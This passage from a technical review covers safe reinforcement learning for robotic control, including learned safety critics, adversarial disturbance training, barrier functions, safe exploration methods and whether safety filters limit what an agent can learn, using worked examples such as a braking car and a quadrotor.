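The discount explains little of this gap, because Chen and colleagues' method did almost as badly as the discounted critic when they set n to 1. All the critics had the same 2,000 training steps, so longer training might help the one-step version. On the real robot, an average of two steps worked slightly better against pushes than an average of 100, perhaps because noisy sensors make the distant future harder to predict. These critics evaluate one given walking policy, so the learned set approximates the states from which that policy stays safe, which may be a much smaller set than the kernel.

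### Learning from failure labels alone

A margin gives the learner a signal at every step. The doomed car's distance to the wall falls steadily, whereas a binary label stays at 0 until the crash 1.7 seconds later. But a binary label is much easier to supply. For a walking robot, someone would have to combine the height and tilt of its body into a single margin, but anyone can see whether it has fallen.

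Many safety critics learn from such labels and output a discounted risk between 0 and 1. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) shows that a discounted safety value is the probability that the agent stays safe until a random stopping time, which comes after about 100 steps on average when γ = 0.99. The risk is the probability of failing before then, so it depends on both how likely failure is and how soon it comes. If failure is certain in 91 steps, the risk is 0.4, the same as for a 40% chance of failing at the next step. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter would accept a state from which failure is certain in 70 steps.

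Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, therefore drop the discount. Let i(s) be 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Their critic b(s, a) should be 1 if failure is unavoidable after action a, and 0 otherwise:

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) min over a′ of b(s′, a′).

A state-action pair is unsafe if the agent has already failed, or if every action in the next state is unsafe. Like the undiscounted recursion for V, this equation has several solutions, one of which marks every state as unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution describes a safe set that no state outside it can reach. A solution may still leave out part of the kernel if no state in that part can reach the set.

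To rule out the useless solution, the algorithm needs some state-action pairs that engineers already know to be safe. In a test with a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, these were pairs near the upright position. The agent then chose at random among the actions that its current critic classified as safe, and used the resulting failures to correct the critic. After each round of data collection, the network trained until its outputs satisfied the equation on every stored transition. The algorithm caused fewer failures during training than the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues. But the pendulum has only two state variables, and satisfying the equation on stored transitions does not prove that it holds between them.

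*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* also uses binary labels, but trains on a fixed set of recordings. It follows the elimination algorithm for the kernel, training a new classifier in each round. A recorded transition is a positive example if it contained no violation and ended in the set from the previous round. The labels stay 0 or 1 however long the horizon gets, so the signal doesn't fade as discounted values do.

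Wrongly deleting a state is worse here than wrongly keeping one. A later round can still remove a doomed state, but a deleted state never returns, and its loss may cause the deletion of states that depended on it. The method therefore keeps every recorded state that is followed by enough safe steps in the recording. It can discover an escape only if the policy that produced the data used that escape often enough. The resulting agent met the limit on average cost in all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. Learning causes no new failures, but the recordings must contain past failures, because otherwise the method has nothing to eliminate.

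### Training against an adversary

Most of the critics above do not account for the worst disturbance. For a robust safe set, the recursion needs a minimum over all disturbances, but no one can try every possible push on a robot at every step. Adversarial training replaces this search with a second policy that learns to cause failures.

Kai-Chieh Hsu and colleagues introduced an influential version, ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), in 2023. Ganai and colleagues list a system with five state variables as its largest published test. The April 2026 method of Oh and colleagues, which builds on it, trains three networks:

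- The safety critic Q(s, a, w) estimates the smallest margin that will follow if the controller takes action a and the disturbance is w.
- The controller chooses a to make Q as large as possible.
- The adversary sees the controller's action and chooses w to make Q as small as possible.

After each transition, training moves Q(s, a, w) toward

(1 − γ)g(s′) + γ min{g(s′), Q(s′, a′, w′)},

where a′ and w′ are the actions that the controller and the adversary would choose next. This is the discounted recursion again, with the margin measured one step later. The adversary learns faster than the controller, so it always stays close to the best attack on the current controller. If both learned at the same speed, they could chase each other in circles. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a related scheme converges, but only locally, so there may be a stronger attack that the adversary never finds.

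The gradual filter described earlier limits how much of its margin the robot may lose in one step. It checks that V(f(s, a, w)) ≥ β(V(s)) for every disturbance w, which requires the model f. Oh and colleagues replace V(f(s, a, w)) with the critic's Q(s, a, w), so the filter can run without f. If the critic were exact, the filter would still keep the robot safe wherever it started in the robust kernel.

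But an adversary trained against one good controller may be weak against others, and the filter has to evaluate many actions that this controller would never take. Oh and colleagues therefore trained another adversary against controllers from different stages of several training runs. When the filter runs, this network immediately estimates the worst disturbance, so the filter doesn't have to search for it.

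For a pendulum with two state variables, the learned set nearly filled the kernel computed on a grid. In the larger test, a simulated four-legged robot never failed with the gradual filter but often failed with the switching filter. The robot counted as failing if any corner of its body came within 10 centimetres of the ground.

The result shows robustness against this adversary, but not against every push of up to 50 newtons. The proof for the learned filter covers only disturbance policies close to the trained one, and assumes the trained one is the worst among them. Adversarial training also causes failures on purpose, which does little harm in a simulator but would soon damage a real robot.

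### Counting the viable actions

A safety value gives the distance to failure, whereas *A Learnable Safety Measure* defines a measure Λ(s) as the number of viable actions in state s or, if actions are continuous, the size of the range they cover. In state 3 of the small spaceship model, only one action avoids a crash, so Λ(3) = 1. In state 4, Λ is zero because no action is viable.

The braking car can choose any acceleration from −5 to 5 m/s². At 20 metres and 10 m/s, every choice is viable, so Λ = 10. At the same distance and 14 m/s, only braking at about 3.6 m/s² or harder is viable, so Λ is about 1.4. When Λ is small, the controller must be precise, because a slightly wrong action would take the car out of the kernel.

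The learner estimates Λ_Q(s, a), the measure of the state reached by taking action a in state s. It needs only a flag for failure, not a margin function or a model. If an action leads to a failure, the learner records a zero. Otherwise it records its current estimate of Λ for the new state. Only failures provide values that are certain, and this information spreads backward to earlier states and actions. With finitely many states and actions and endless random sampling, the estimates for all non-viable actions converge to zero.

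To learn from few samples, the method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs. For each state-action pair, the model estimates Λ_Q and the uncertainty of that estimate, so the learner can calculate the probability that the action is viable. The method applies two thresholds to this probability.

- The optimistic set contains every pair for which P(Λ_Q > 0) exceeds a low threshold. The learner uses this set to count the viable actions in each new state. If the count were too pessimistic, a viable action could receive a zero and the error could spread.
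- The cautious set contains the pairs for which P(Λ_Q > λ) exceeds a higher threshold, where λ is a minimum number or range of viable actions. The agent acts only within this set and picks the action with the greatest uncertainty, to learn as much as possible. If the set contains no action for the current state, it takes the one most likely to be safe.

The first simulation used a continuous version of the spaceship and started from a deliberately wrong estimate that lay mostly outside the true set. After 250 samples, the learned set had nearly converged to the true one, and about 20 of the samples (8%) had ended in a crash.

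The second simulation used a standard simplified model of running, a point mass on a springy leg. The controller chose the leg's landing angle once per stride. The researchers tuned the Gaussian process with a model whose spring was 20% too soft. After 500 samples the learner had found most of the viable set without overestimating it, again with failures in 8% of samples.

The failures clustered at one edge of the set, where the measure drops abruptly. Elsewhere the measure shrinks gradually toward zero, so the Gaussian process could estimate the boundary from nearby safe samples, with few failures or none. Counting viable actions thus gives advance warning that a yes-or-no label would not. But both examples have only one state variable and one action variable, and Gaussian processes become hard to use in high dimensions. *A Learnable Safety Measure* recommends the method for robots that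 are hard to model and whose failures are costly but not critical, such as small legged robots.

### Learning the safe set and the task together

The methods above learn a safe set first and leave the task to another policy. Other methods learn the safe set and the task policy together. This is circular, because the agent should pursue reward only in states where it can stay safe, but which states those are depends on a policy that is still changing.

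Yu and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL). As Ganai and colleagues describe it, the method distinguishes two kinds of starting state. From a state inside the kernel, the policy should earn as much reward as possible and never violate a constraint. From a state outside it, where some violation is unavoidable, the policy should make the worst violation as small as possible. If R(s) is the expected return and H(s) is the worst violation on the policy's path, the objective is

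maximise the average of R(s) for s inside the kernel and −H(s) for s outside,

subject to H(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state inside the kernel.

The algorithm enforces the constraint with a separate penalty weight for each state, called a Lagrange multiplier. Where the policy still causes a violation, the multiplier rises until safety outweighs reward. An expected-cost budget has only one multiplier for all states, so an agent can offset a violation in one place with good behaviour in another. Yu and colleagues tested RCRL on systems with up to 112 state variables, most of them readings from simulated laser scanners.

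RCRL assumes that the environment is deterministic. If transitions or actions are random, almost every state may have a small chance of failure, and the worst violation says little about how likely a failure is. RESPO, which Ganai and colleagues published in 2023, therefore learns the lowest achievable probability φ(s) of ever entering a failure state:

φ(s) = 1 in a failure state, and otherwise the lowest expected φ(s′) that a policy can achieve.

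This method balances reward against violations in each state using this probability instead of yes-or-no membership in the kernel. Its largest published test had 76 state variables. For both methods, the violation signal is zero in every state outside the failure set, so they can learn to avoid failures only after causing some.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* combines the two goals in a single value. Leaving out the disturbance and writing Q_safe for the safety value of the current policy, the recursion is

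Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, g(s)} + γ min{r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), Q_safe(s, a)}.

The safety value caps the reward. If an action could earn 80 points but leads to a crash with a safety value of −1, the inner minimum is −1. The agent learns Q_safe faster than Q, so the cap keeps up with the changing policy.

In safe states the ceiling must be high enough not to cut off legitimate reward, so designers multiply the margin g by a large factor. If the reward is at most 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and the policy's safety value never falls below 0.1, the proof requires a factor of about 1,000. Such large factors can make training unstable, and in practice designers have to find a workable one by trial and error.

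JointSAC, the neural version, was trained against an adversary on 11 simulated robot tasks. Across 1,500 test episodes per task, its average cost was at most 0.03 per episode, and on seven tasks it was zero. A least-restrictive filter's average cost reached 0.35 on one task. A common method that limits expected cost with a single penalty weight averaged 153 on another, though its results varied greatly between runs. The convergence proof covers finite tables, not neural networks. The method also requires a continuous margin function and a fully observed state.

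### Fitting a barrier function to data

A neural network can also learn a control barrier function h directly. Designers typically combine three penalties in its training objective:

- a penalty if h is negative in a state known to be safe
- a penalty if h is positive in a state known to be unsafe
- a penalty if h falls faster than the barrier inequality ḣ ≥ −α(h) allows

The last penalty moves the boundary back from the failure set. Suppose a network has learned h = d, the distance to the wall, and α(h) = h. This h satisfies the first two conditions. But half a second after the car at 20 metres and 16 m/s starts braking fully, it is 12.6 metres from the wall and approaching it at 13.5 m/s. The inequality allows h to fall at no more than 12.6 m/s there, so training has to change h.

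Barrier functions can sometimes be learned without failures. Oh and colleagues cite work by Lars Lindemann and others that learns them from an expert's safe demonstrations. Such data do not show whether the expert avoided a region because it was dangerous or because there was no reason to go there. A cautious method has to exclude both kinds of region, so the learned set may be much smaller than the kernel. Engineers must also give Lindemann and colleagues' method a model of the system and a bound on the model's error, which in effect replace the knowledge that other learners gain by failing.

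A learned barrier function may also be wrong between its training points. Chen and colleagues point out that the inequality has to hold at every state in a continuous space, while training usually checks it only at sampled states. Even a network with zero training penalty needs separate verification before anyone can treat its set as safe.

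## Can an agent stay safe while the safe set is still being learned?

An agent can learn by failing in a simulator, but on a real machine a single failure may end the learning. The agent should therefore be safe from its first step, when it still knows very little about what its actions do. Nobody can guarantee this without some prior knowledge.

Suppose an agent controlling a robot has two actions, A and B. One is harmless and the other destroys the robot, but nothing indicates which is which. Let p be the probability that the agent tries A first. It fails with probability p if A is the fatal action and 1 − p if B is. The agent has the same information in both cases until it acts, so p is the same in both, and any learning algorithm must fail with probability at least ½ in one of them. If the agent also had a harmless third action, such as standing still, it could avoid failure forever by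 repeating that action, but it would learn nothing about A or B.

To guarantee safety from the first step while the agent learns, engineers have to supply prior knowledge or assumptions. They may know a small safe set and a policy that stays in it. They may have a model, with bounds on its error, that predicts an action's effect before the agent tries it. Or they may assume some regularity, so that if one action is harmless, very similar actions are too. Most methods need a combination of these. As Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues explain in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), a slight change of policy can completely change the behaviour of a system with discontinuous dynamics, so past experience would guarantee nothing about the next attempt.

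Much of the theory of exploration avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) rejects this assumption for most physical systems, which would break long before the agent had explored enough. It treats a policy as safe if the agent can still return. Finding the best exploration policy among all safe ones is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The paper's algorithm considers only some of the safe policies, so it is safe but may explore less well than possible.

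### Growing a safe set from the inside

Most methods with a guarantee follow the same loop:

1. Start in a small set that engineers already know to be safe.
2. Collect data there, preferably where the model is least certain.
3. Use the data to tighten the bounds on the dynamics.
4. Compute a new safe set from the tighter bounds, and go back to step 2.

For example, suppose engineers test a car by driving it at a chosen speed and braking 20 metres from a wall. They know only that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², so the highest speed they can call safe is √80, or about 8.9 m/s. They test the car up to that speed and measure 4.4 m/s² every time. The brakes might still be weaker at higher speeds. But if the engineers can assume that braking power changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each additional m/s of speed, the brakes must deliver at least 4.03 m/s² at 12.6 m/s. The car would then stop within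 19.7 metres, so 12.6 m/s is safe to test. If the car again brakes at 4.4 m/s², then by the same reasoning they can test 13.1 m/s in the next round. With more such rounds, the limit approaches 13.3 m/s, the highest speed from which brakes delivering 4.4 m/s² can stop the car within 20 metres.

In most of this research, a Gaussian process supplies the bounds. After n measurements it gives an estimate μₙ(s, a) of the next state and a standard deviation σₙ(s, a), which is small near the data and grows with distance from them. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that there is a factor βₙ for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

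‖f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)‖ ≤ βₙσₙ(s, a) for all s, a and n.

The inequality has to hold for every state, action and round at once, so δ limits the risk of the whole training run, not just each step. The designer has to assume in advance a limit on how quickly the unknown dynamics can vary. If they vary faster than that, the bounds may be too narrow, and the agent may leave the safe set while the computation still classifies it as safe.

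### A drone that checks its own bounds

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, combine such bounds with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. They divide the dynamics into a known model and an unknown disturbance d(s), which covers everything the model omits, such as aerodynamic effects. The disturbance depends only on the state and cannot change abruptly from one state to the next. A Gaussian process converts measured deviations from the model into a set D(s) of possible disturbances in each state. The reachability computation then assumes the worst disturbance in D(s), and the result defines a least-restrictive filter that works with any learning algorithm.

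In a test of the framework, a small quadrotor had to learn to follow a vertical path close to the ground. It learned by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly in the direction that seems to earn more reward. Although the safety analysis treated the vehicle as a point mass, the quadrotor learned a suitable controller without crashing, even when its initial policy was uninformative.

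The filter also checks its own bounds during flight. Let m be the distance between the disturbance it currently observes and the edge of D(s). Suppose that d changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance in the state space, that the edge of D changes by at most L₂, and that the state moves at a rate of at most C. The bounds then remain correct for at least

Δt = m / ((L₁ + L₂)C).

If m is 0.6, L₁ + L₂ is 0.3 and C is 2, they hold for at least one second. As m approaches zero, the model may soon become unreliable, so the filter takes over even if the quadrotor is well inside the computed safe set.

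To test this, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan that the quadrotor had never encountered. Without the check, the quadrotor could hit the ground even while following the robust safety policy, because the airflow was outside the bounds the policy assumed. With the check, it detected the mismatch and retreated from the disturbed region. The framework keeps the system safe with high probability as long as D(s) contains the true disturbance in the states where the filter must act. The demonstrations used only a few state variables because both parts of the method scale poorly.

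### Regions of attraction and routes back

A safe set can also grow without a reachability computation. A region of attraction is a set of states from which a given controller brings the system to a target, such as a pendulum's upright position, without leaving the set. It is therefore a safe set if it contains no failure state. Engineers prove that a set is a region of attraction with a Lyapunov function J, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step from a non-target state with J(s) ≤ c lowers J, the system never leaves the set of states with J(s) ≤ c and eventually reaches the target.

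Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, learned such a region for a fixed controller from experiments that never left it. The 2017 method also improves the controller. For each state on a grid and each action, it calculates the highest value U(s, a) that J could have after the step, given the uncertainty of the model. It accepts the pair only if

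U(s, a) < J(s) − Lτ,

where τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L limits how much the change in J can vary between grid points. The method then looks for the policy with the largest c for which every grid state with J(s) ≤ c passes.

Suppose J(s) = 3 and the model predicts that an action will lower it to 2.8, with an error of up to 0.4. The next value could be 3.2, so the method rejects the action. If more data from nearby states reduce the error to 0.1, the next value is at most 2.9, and the action passes as long as Lτ is below 0.1. The region can therefore grow without the agent ever leaving it.

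Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every region the method computes lies inside the true region of attraction of its policy. In a simulation, they improved a neural network that balanced a pendulum, and the pendulum never fell in the process. The proof requires dynamics and policies that vary smoothly enough, a suitable function J, and an initial policy that already stabilises the system in some small region. Engineers can often design that policy with a rough model, because most models are fairly accurate near the target. Like other methods that require the agent to reach a target, this one can leave out part of the viability kernel.

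*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) treats a different case, in which the agent knows where its actions lead but not which states are dangerous. A rover with a map but no measurements of the slopes would be in this position. Let l(s) be a lower bound on the unknown margin g(s), based on noisy measurements. A new state s′ counts as safe if the agent already knows a safe state s with

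l(s) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ 0,

where L limits how quickly the margin can change. If l(s) is 6 and the margin changes by at most 2 per metre, every state within 3 metres is safe.

The agent also needs a safe way to reach the new state and a safe way back, or it might drive into a hollow that it cannot leave. With probability at least 1 − δ, it stays within the states that it could safely reach and return from if it knew every margin exactly. The paper also proves that the agent eventually explores nearly all of them, up to a chosen accuracy. Because it avoids risk, the agent never explores a safe area that it could reach only by crossing a dangerous one.

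An agent can avoid this tension by exploring only in simulation. In *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, Cohen and Belta (2022) have an agent learn a model from its actual path and use that model to simulate states it has never visited. A barrier function given in advance protects the real system throughout. Safety therefore does not depend on whether learning succeeds, but the safe set never grows.

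### Which actions does the agent have to try?

The expanding methods enlarge the safe set as far as possible. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that a filter for one task policy can work with a much smaller set. The filter has a set K of allowed state-action pairs, and in each state it chooses the allowed action closest to the one the task policy proposes.

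They call a pair critical if the state is viable, the action is not, and the action is at least as close to the proposal as the closest viable action is. This definition is narrower than the one in *Viability of Future Actions*, which includes every non-viable action in a viable state. Suppose K contains the closest viable action in every viable state. They prove that

the filter with K acts exactly like a filter that knows all viable actions if and only if K contains no critical pair.

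When the car is at 20 metres and 14 m/s and the task policy selects coasting, the closest viable action is to brake at about 3.6 m/s². K has to exclude the critical actions, which are gentler braking, coasting, and acceleration of up to 3.6 m/s². It may wrongly allow full acceleration at 5 m/s², so it doesn't have to be a subset of the viable pairs. The filter would never choose full acceleration, because braking at 3.6 m/s² is closer to coasting. K may also wrongly forbid full braking. The learner doesn't need accurate information about either full acceleration or full braking.

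In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has to try actions that currently look inferior, or it may never discover that they are better. An agent learning the safe set can instead follow the filtered task policy. If K still contains a critical action that the filter prefers, the agent will take it and discover the mistake. This reduces the number of experiments but does not make them safe, because the agent may discover the mistake by failing.

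Massiani and colleagues tested the idea on the continuous version of the spaceship from *A Learnable Safety Measure*, using the same Gaussian-process learner and a cautious initial estimate. With a task policy whose thrust depended linearly on height, the agent collected 196 samples over 20 episodes and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. The learned set was 43% smaller than the true set of viable pairs, but the filtered actions differed from the best viable ones by an average of only 2% of the action range, and by at most 10%.

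In the second test, the task policy chose actions at random. It could propose any action, so every non-viable action in a viable state was critical and the learner needed to learn the whole viable set. After 197 samples, its estimate of the set was only 9% too small. The first learner had almost the same amount of data but had concentrated on the part of the set that its policy needed.

Both policies were fixed, but a reinforcement learning agent keeps changing its policy, and the critical pairs change with it. A set that was sufficient for an earlier policy may contain actions that are critical for the current one. Massiani and colleagues leave open how much additional exploration these changes require.

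### Fewer failures without a full guarantee

The expanding methods limit the probability of any failure during training to at most δ if their assumptions hold. For a robot with many joints, those assumptions are hard to check and the sets are hard to compute. Three methods from 2026 need less computation or less knowledge of the system, but none of them guarantees safety throughout training. They are Dyna-SAuR, from *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*; kernel-based safe exploration (KBSE), from *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026); and the method in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026).

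| Method | Guarantee during training | Failures during training | Failures of the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-SAuR | None | At most 1 per run on the cart-and-pole task | At least 100 times as many on both tasks |
| KBSE | None | 24 to 105,113 per task | Not reported |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Only for a fixed set tested on fresh data | None in 30 runs with either learner | At least one in 21 of 30 runs with either learner |

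Dyna-SAuR uses seven neural networks to predict the next state. Their predictions tend to agree where the networks have enough data and differ elsewhere. The safety filter trains entirely inside this learned model, where leaving the region of agreement brings the same penalty as a failure. The filter then protects the task policy in the real environment, and the new data enlarge the region of agreement for the next round. This is the same expanding loop, but it uses disagreement between the networks' predictions instead of a proven error bound.

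The tests used a simulated cart, which had to reach a goal near the end of its track while balancing a pole, and a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. The baselines were a standard method that limits expected cost, another method that learns a filter, and a model-based learner with no safety mechanism. This last learner earned the most reward on both tasks.

But Dyna-SAuR needs initial data before it can keep an agent safe. Its appendix describes safety without any prior knowledge as "an ill-defined problem". The method needed 30,000 steps of initial data for the cart and 4 million for the walker, while each later round used only 40,000. The researchers collected the initial data by running a stabilising controller with many random actions mixed in and no safety constraints. The totals in the table exclude failures from this phase. The comparison is still reasonably fair,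 because every baseline received either the same data or the same number of uncounted steps. However, the walker can fall during its first 4 million steps, so it is not safe from the start. On a real robot, engineers would need to get the initial data from existing records or a careful human operator.

KBSE learns a barrier function B for systems with random transitions. Its sign is the reverse of the earlier convention, so B is low at the start and high in failure states. If B is at most η at the start and at least ν in every failure state, and its expected value rises by at most c per step, then

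P(failure within T steps) ≤ (η + cT)/ν.

With η = 0.1, ν = 1, c = 0.001 and T = 200, the probability of failure is at most 30%. KBSE estimates the expected rise in B without a model by taking a weighted average of B over recorded next states. Transitions that began in a similar state with a similar action get more weight. This average is called a conditional mean embedding.

During training, however, the algorithm corrects an action only after the system has entered a forbidden state, so it shortens violations more than it prevents them. This makes sense only when violations do no lasting damage, as in most of these tests, where a simulated robot had to keep its body above a certain height. The worst result was for a four-legged robot, which had 105,113 violations in 600,000 steps. A humanoid had 923 in a million steps, and an inverted pendulum had 24 in 200,000.

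The violations did not always become much rarer with practice. In a pendulum-swinging task, 90% of them occurred in the first 82% of training, compared with the first 90% if they had been spread evenly. Majumdar and colleagues consider such counts inapplicable to the four baselines, which have no probability threshold. This is unconvincing, because one can count how often an agent enters a forbidden state without such a threshold. They compare KBSE with the baselines only after training, when KBSE had no violations on five of seven tasks. Its lower bound on the probability of staying safe, which ranges from 57% to 97%, also applies to the trained policy.

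Hashimoto and colleagues come closest to a guarantee. They look for a set in which the agent can remain for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. Working backward from step N, their algorithm estimates the probability of staying in the set and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. A shield then blocks actions for which the result is below 1 − ε. The agent needs a working shield to start with.

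The proof covers a set chosen before anyone looks at the data. If an algorithm searches many sets and keeps one that passes, that set may have passed partly by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore propose using one dataset to find a larger set and an independent dataset to certify it before the shield adopts it. Each further enlargement needs fresh certification data, which the agent must not use for learning. They regard repeated online updates without this separation as a practical procedure and do not claim that the guarantee covers them.

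They tested the shield on a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to build momentum by rolling back and forth, a task with two state variables and three actions. A neural-network learner and a simpler linear learner each completed 9 of 30 training runs without a safety violation when unshielded, and all 30 with the shield. The number of runs in which the car reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for the neural-network learner but fell from 23 to 20 for the linear one, perhaps because the shield blocked some of the moves the car needed to build momentum. In these experiments, a tuning parameter, rather than the theorem's confidence level, set the allowance for uncertainty, so the evidence for safety comes from the runs and not from the theorem. With 30 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten at 95% confidence.

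## Does a safety filter reduce what the agent can learn to achieve?

With a perfect safety filter, an agent can still learn the best policy that never fails, as Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025. The common view that filtering hinders learning has some basis, though. When a filter overrides an action, the agent learns from an action it did not choose, which can distort its estimates. The agent also never experiences the consequences of its own mistakes, so it may come to depend on the filter. And real filters block some viable actions that a perfect one would allow.

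### How corrections can mislead the learner

When the car is 20 metres from the wall at 14 m/s, only braking at about 3.6 m/s² or harder is viable. A filter that executes the closest viable action therefore turns gentler braking, coasting and full throttle into the same action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. All these proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so an agent that proposes coasting can't learn from slightly different proposals that braking fully might earn more. It can learn this only if it happens to propose braking harder than 3.6 m/s².

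A filter that picks the safe action closest to the agent's choice can also miss the best safe action, as Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. Suppose a robot has two motors with commands x and y, its expected return is 10 − (x − 1)² − 4(y − 1)², and an action is safe only if x + y ≤ 0. Without a filter, the best action is (1, 1), which gives a return of 10. The filter replaces it with the closest safe action, (0, 0), which gives 5, but the best safe action is (−0.6, 0.6), which gives 6.8. The filter misses this action because it minimises distance, which counts errors in x and y equally, while an error in y lowers the return four times as much as the same error in x. For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the highest estimated return instead of using the projection.

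Methods that adjust a policy network directly, by following the gradient of the return, need a different correction. If the network π_θ proposes one action for each state and the boundary of the safe actions is flat, the correct gradient is

∇J = E[∇π_θ(s) M ∇Q(s, a)],

where a is the executed action and Q(s, a) is the expected return after it. The matrix M removes the part of ∇Q that is perpendicular to the boundary, because the filter cancels any change in that direction. In the example, ∇Q at (0, 0) is (2, 8), and M turns it into (−3, 3), which points toward the best safe action. An algorithm that omits M also pushes both commands up by 5. This has no effect in the present state, but a network uses the same weights in many states, so the push can spoil its actions where the filter does not intervene. This is the sense in which projection biases the gradient.

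If the policy samples its proposals at random, the correction is simpler. The algorithm computes the gradient from the probability of the proposed action and the estimated value of the executed one, and Gros and colleagues prove that this gradient is unbiased. The bias therefore comes from treating the two actions as the same, and an algorithm can avoid it by distinguishing them.

### Why the best safe policy survives filtering

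Oh and colleagues keep the two actions apart by treating the filter as part of the environment. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s. The filtered decision process is

(Ω\*, A, P_φ, r_φ, γ), with P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The states of the filtered MDP are those of the viability kernel Ω\*, and the agent may propose any action in A. A_safe(s) is the set of viable actions in state s. The theorem assumes a perfect least-restrictive filter, which leaves every viable action unchanged and replaces every other action with a viable one. It also assumes that every episode starts inside the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the transitions, rewards and filter do not change over time.

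Under these assumptions, the best policy in the filtered process achieves as high a return as the best policy that never fails, provided it is run with the same filter. The proof has four steps.

1. The filter executes only viable actions, so an agent that starts in the kernel never leaves it, however badly it has learned so far.
2. If the agent went through all the actions in A, the filter would execute every action in A_safe(s) and no others. Each viable action passes unchanged, and each of the rest becomes a viable one.
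3. Let R\*(s) be the highest expected return from state s in the filtered process. It satisfies R\*(s) = max over a in A of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[R\*(s′)] }. By step 2, this is the same as maximising r(s, a) + γE[R\*(s′)] over the viable actions alone, which is the equation for the best safe policy. Because γ is less than 1 and rewards are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal in every state of the kernel.
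4. When the agent runs its learned policy through the filter, states, actions and rewards occur with the same probabilities as in the filtered process. A policy whose return is within ε of the best one there is therefore within ε of the best safe policy.

If no action attains the maximum, the same argument works with the least upper bound. The filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that provably converges on such processes also converges on it, provided the algorithm still explores enough.

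In the two-motor example, an agent in the filtered process would learn that proposing (1, 1) earns 5 and proposing (−0.6, 0.6) earns 6.8. The loss Gros and colleagues found arises when the agent chooses its highest-valued action as if there were no filter.

The theorem compares the agent only with policies that never fail. A policy that occasionally crashes may achieve a higher average return, and no filter can preserve that extra return.

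### Smaller sets and slower learning

The proof also works for a filter that keeps the agent in a smaller safe set Ω, if it allows every action that keeps the agent in Ω. The agent can then learn the best policy that stays in Ω, and how much reward it loses by staying there depends on the task. Suppose the car earns reward for its speed as it passes a marker 20 metres from the wall. A filter that assumes half the real braking power limits the car to 10 m/s, although 14.1 m/s would be safe. If the marker is a kilometre from the wall, the same filter allows about 70 m/s, which is faster than an ordinary car can go, so the car loses no reward. A barrier-function filter can reduce the return even if its safe set is the whole kernel, because its α blocks some viable actions.

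The theorem concerns the limit of learning. It does not bound the number of steps or guarantee that a neural network trained by gradient steps will find the best policy. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a single state of a simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic to predict the return of each action, then improved the proposed action by 50 gradient steps. Without a filter, the proposal reached the best action, which was safe. With a filter in the environment, the critic's predicted return barely changed in the direction of the safe set's boundary, so the gradient steps left the proposal outside the safe set. Correcting the proposal did not give the best safe action, even though that action was still available.

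### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on the car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The car steers by driving two wheels at different speeds. In the Goal task, it must reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

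Oh and colleagues trained the task policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. They combined it with two filters that shared a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter relied on a learned safety value. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the simulated car came almost to rest without failing. The baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which keeps expected cost within a limit. Each method was run with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

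| Method | Violations while the task policy trained | Final return on Goal | Final return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None | Similar to SAC alone | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either baseline | Similar to SAC alone | Similar to SAC alone |
| SAC alone | Most on Circle | Similar to both filtered versions | Below the rollout-based filter |
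| CPO | Most on Goal | Much lower within the step limit | Very low within the step limit |

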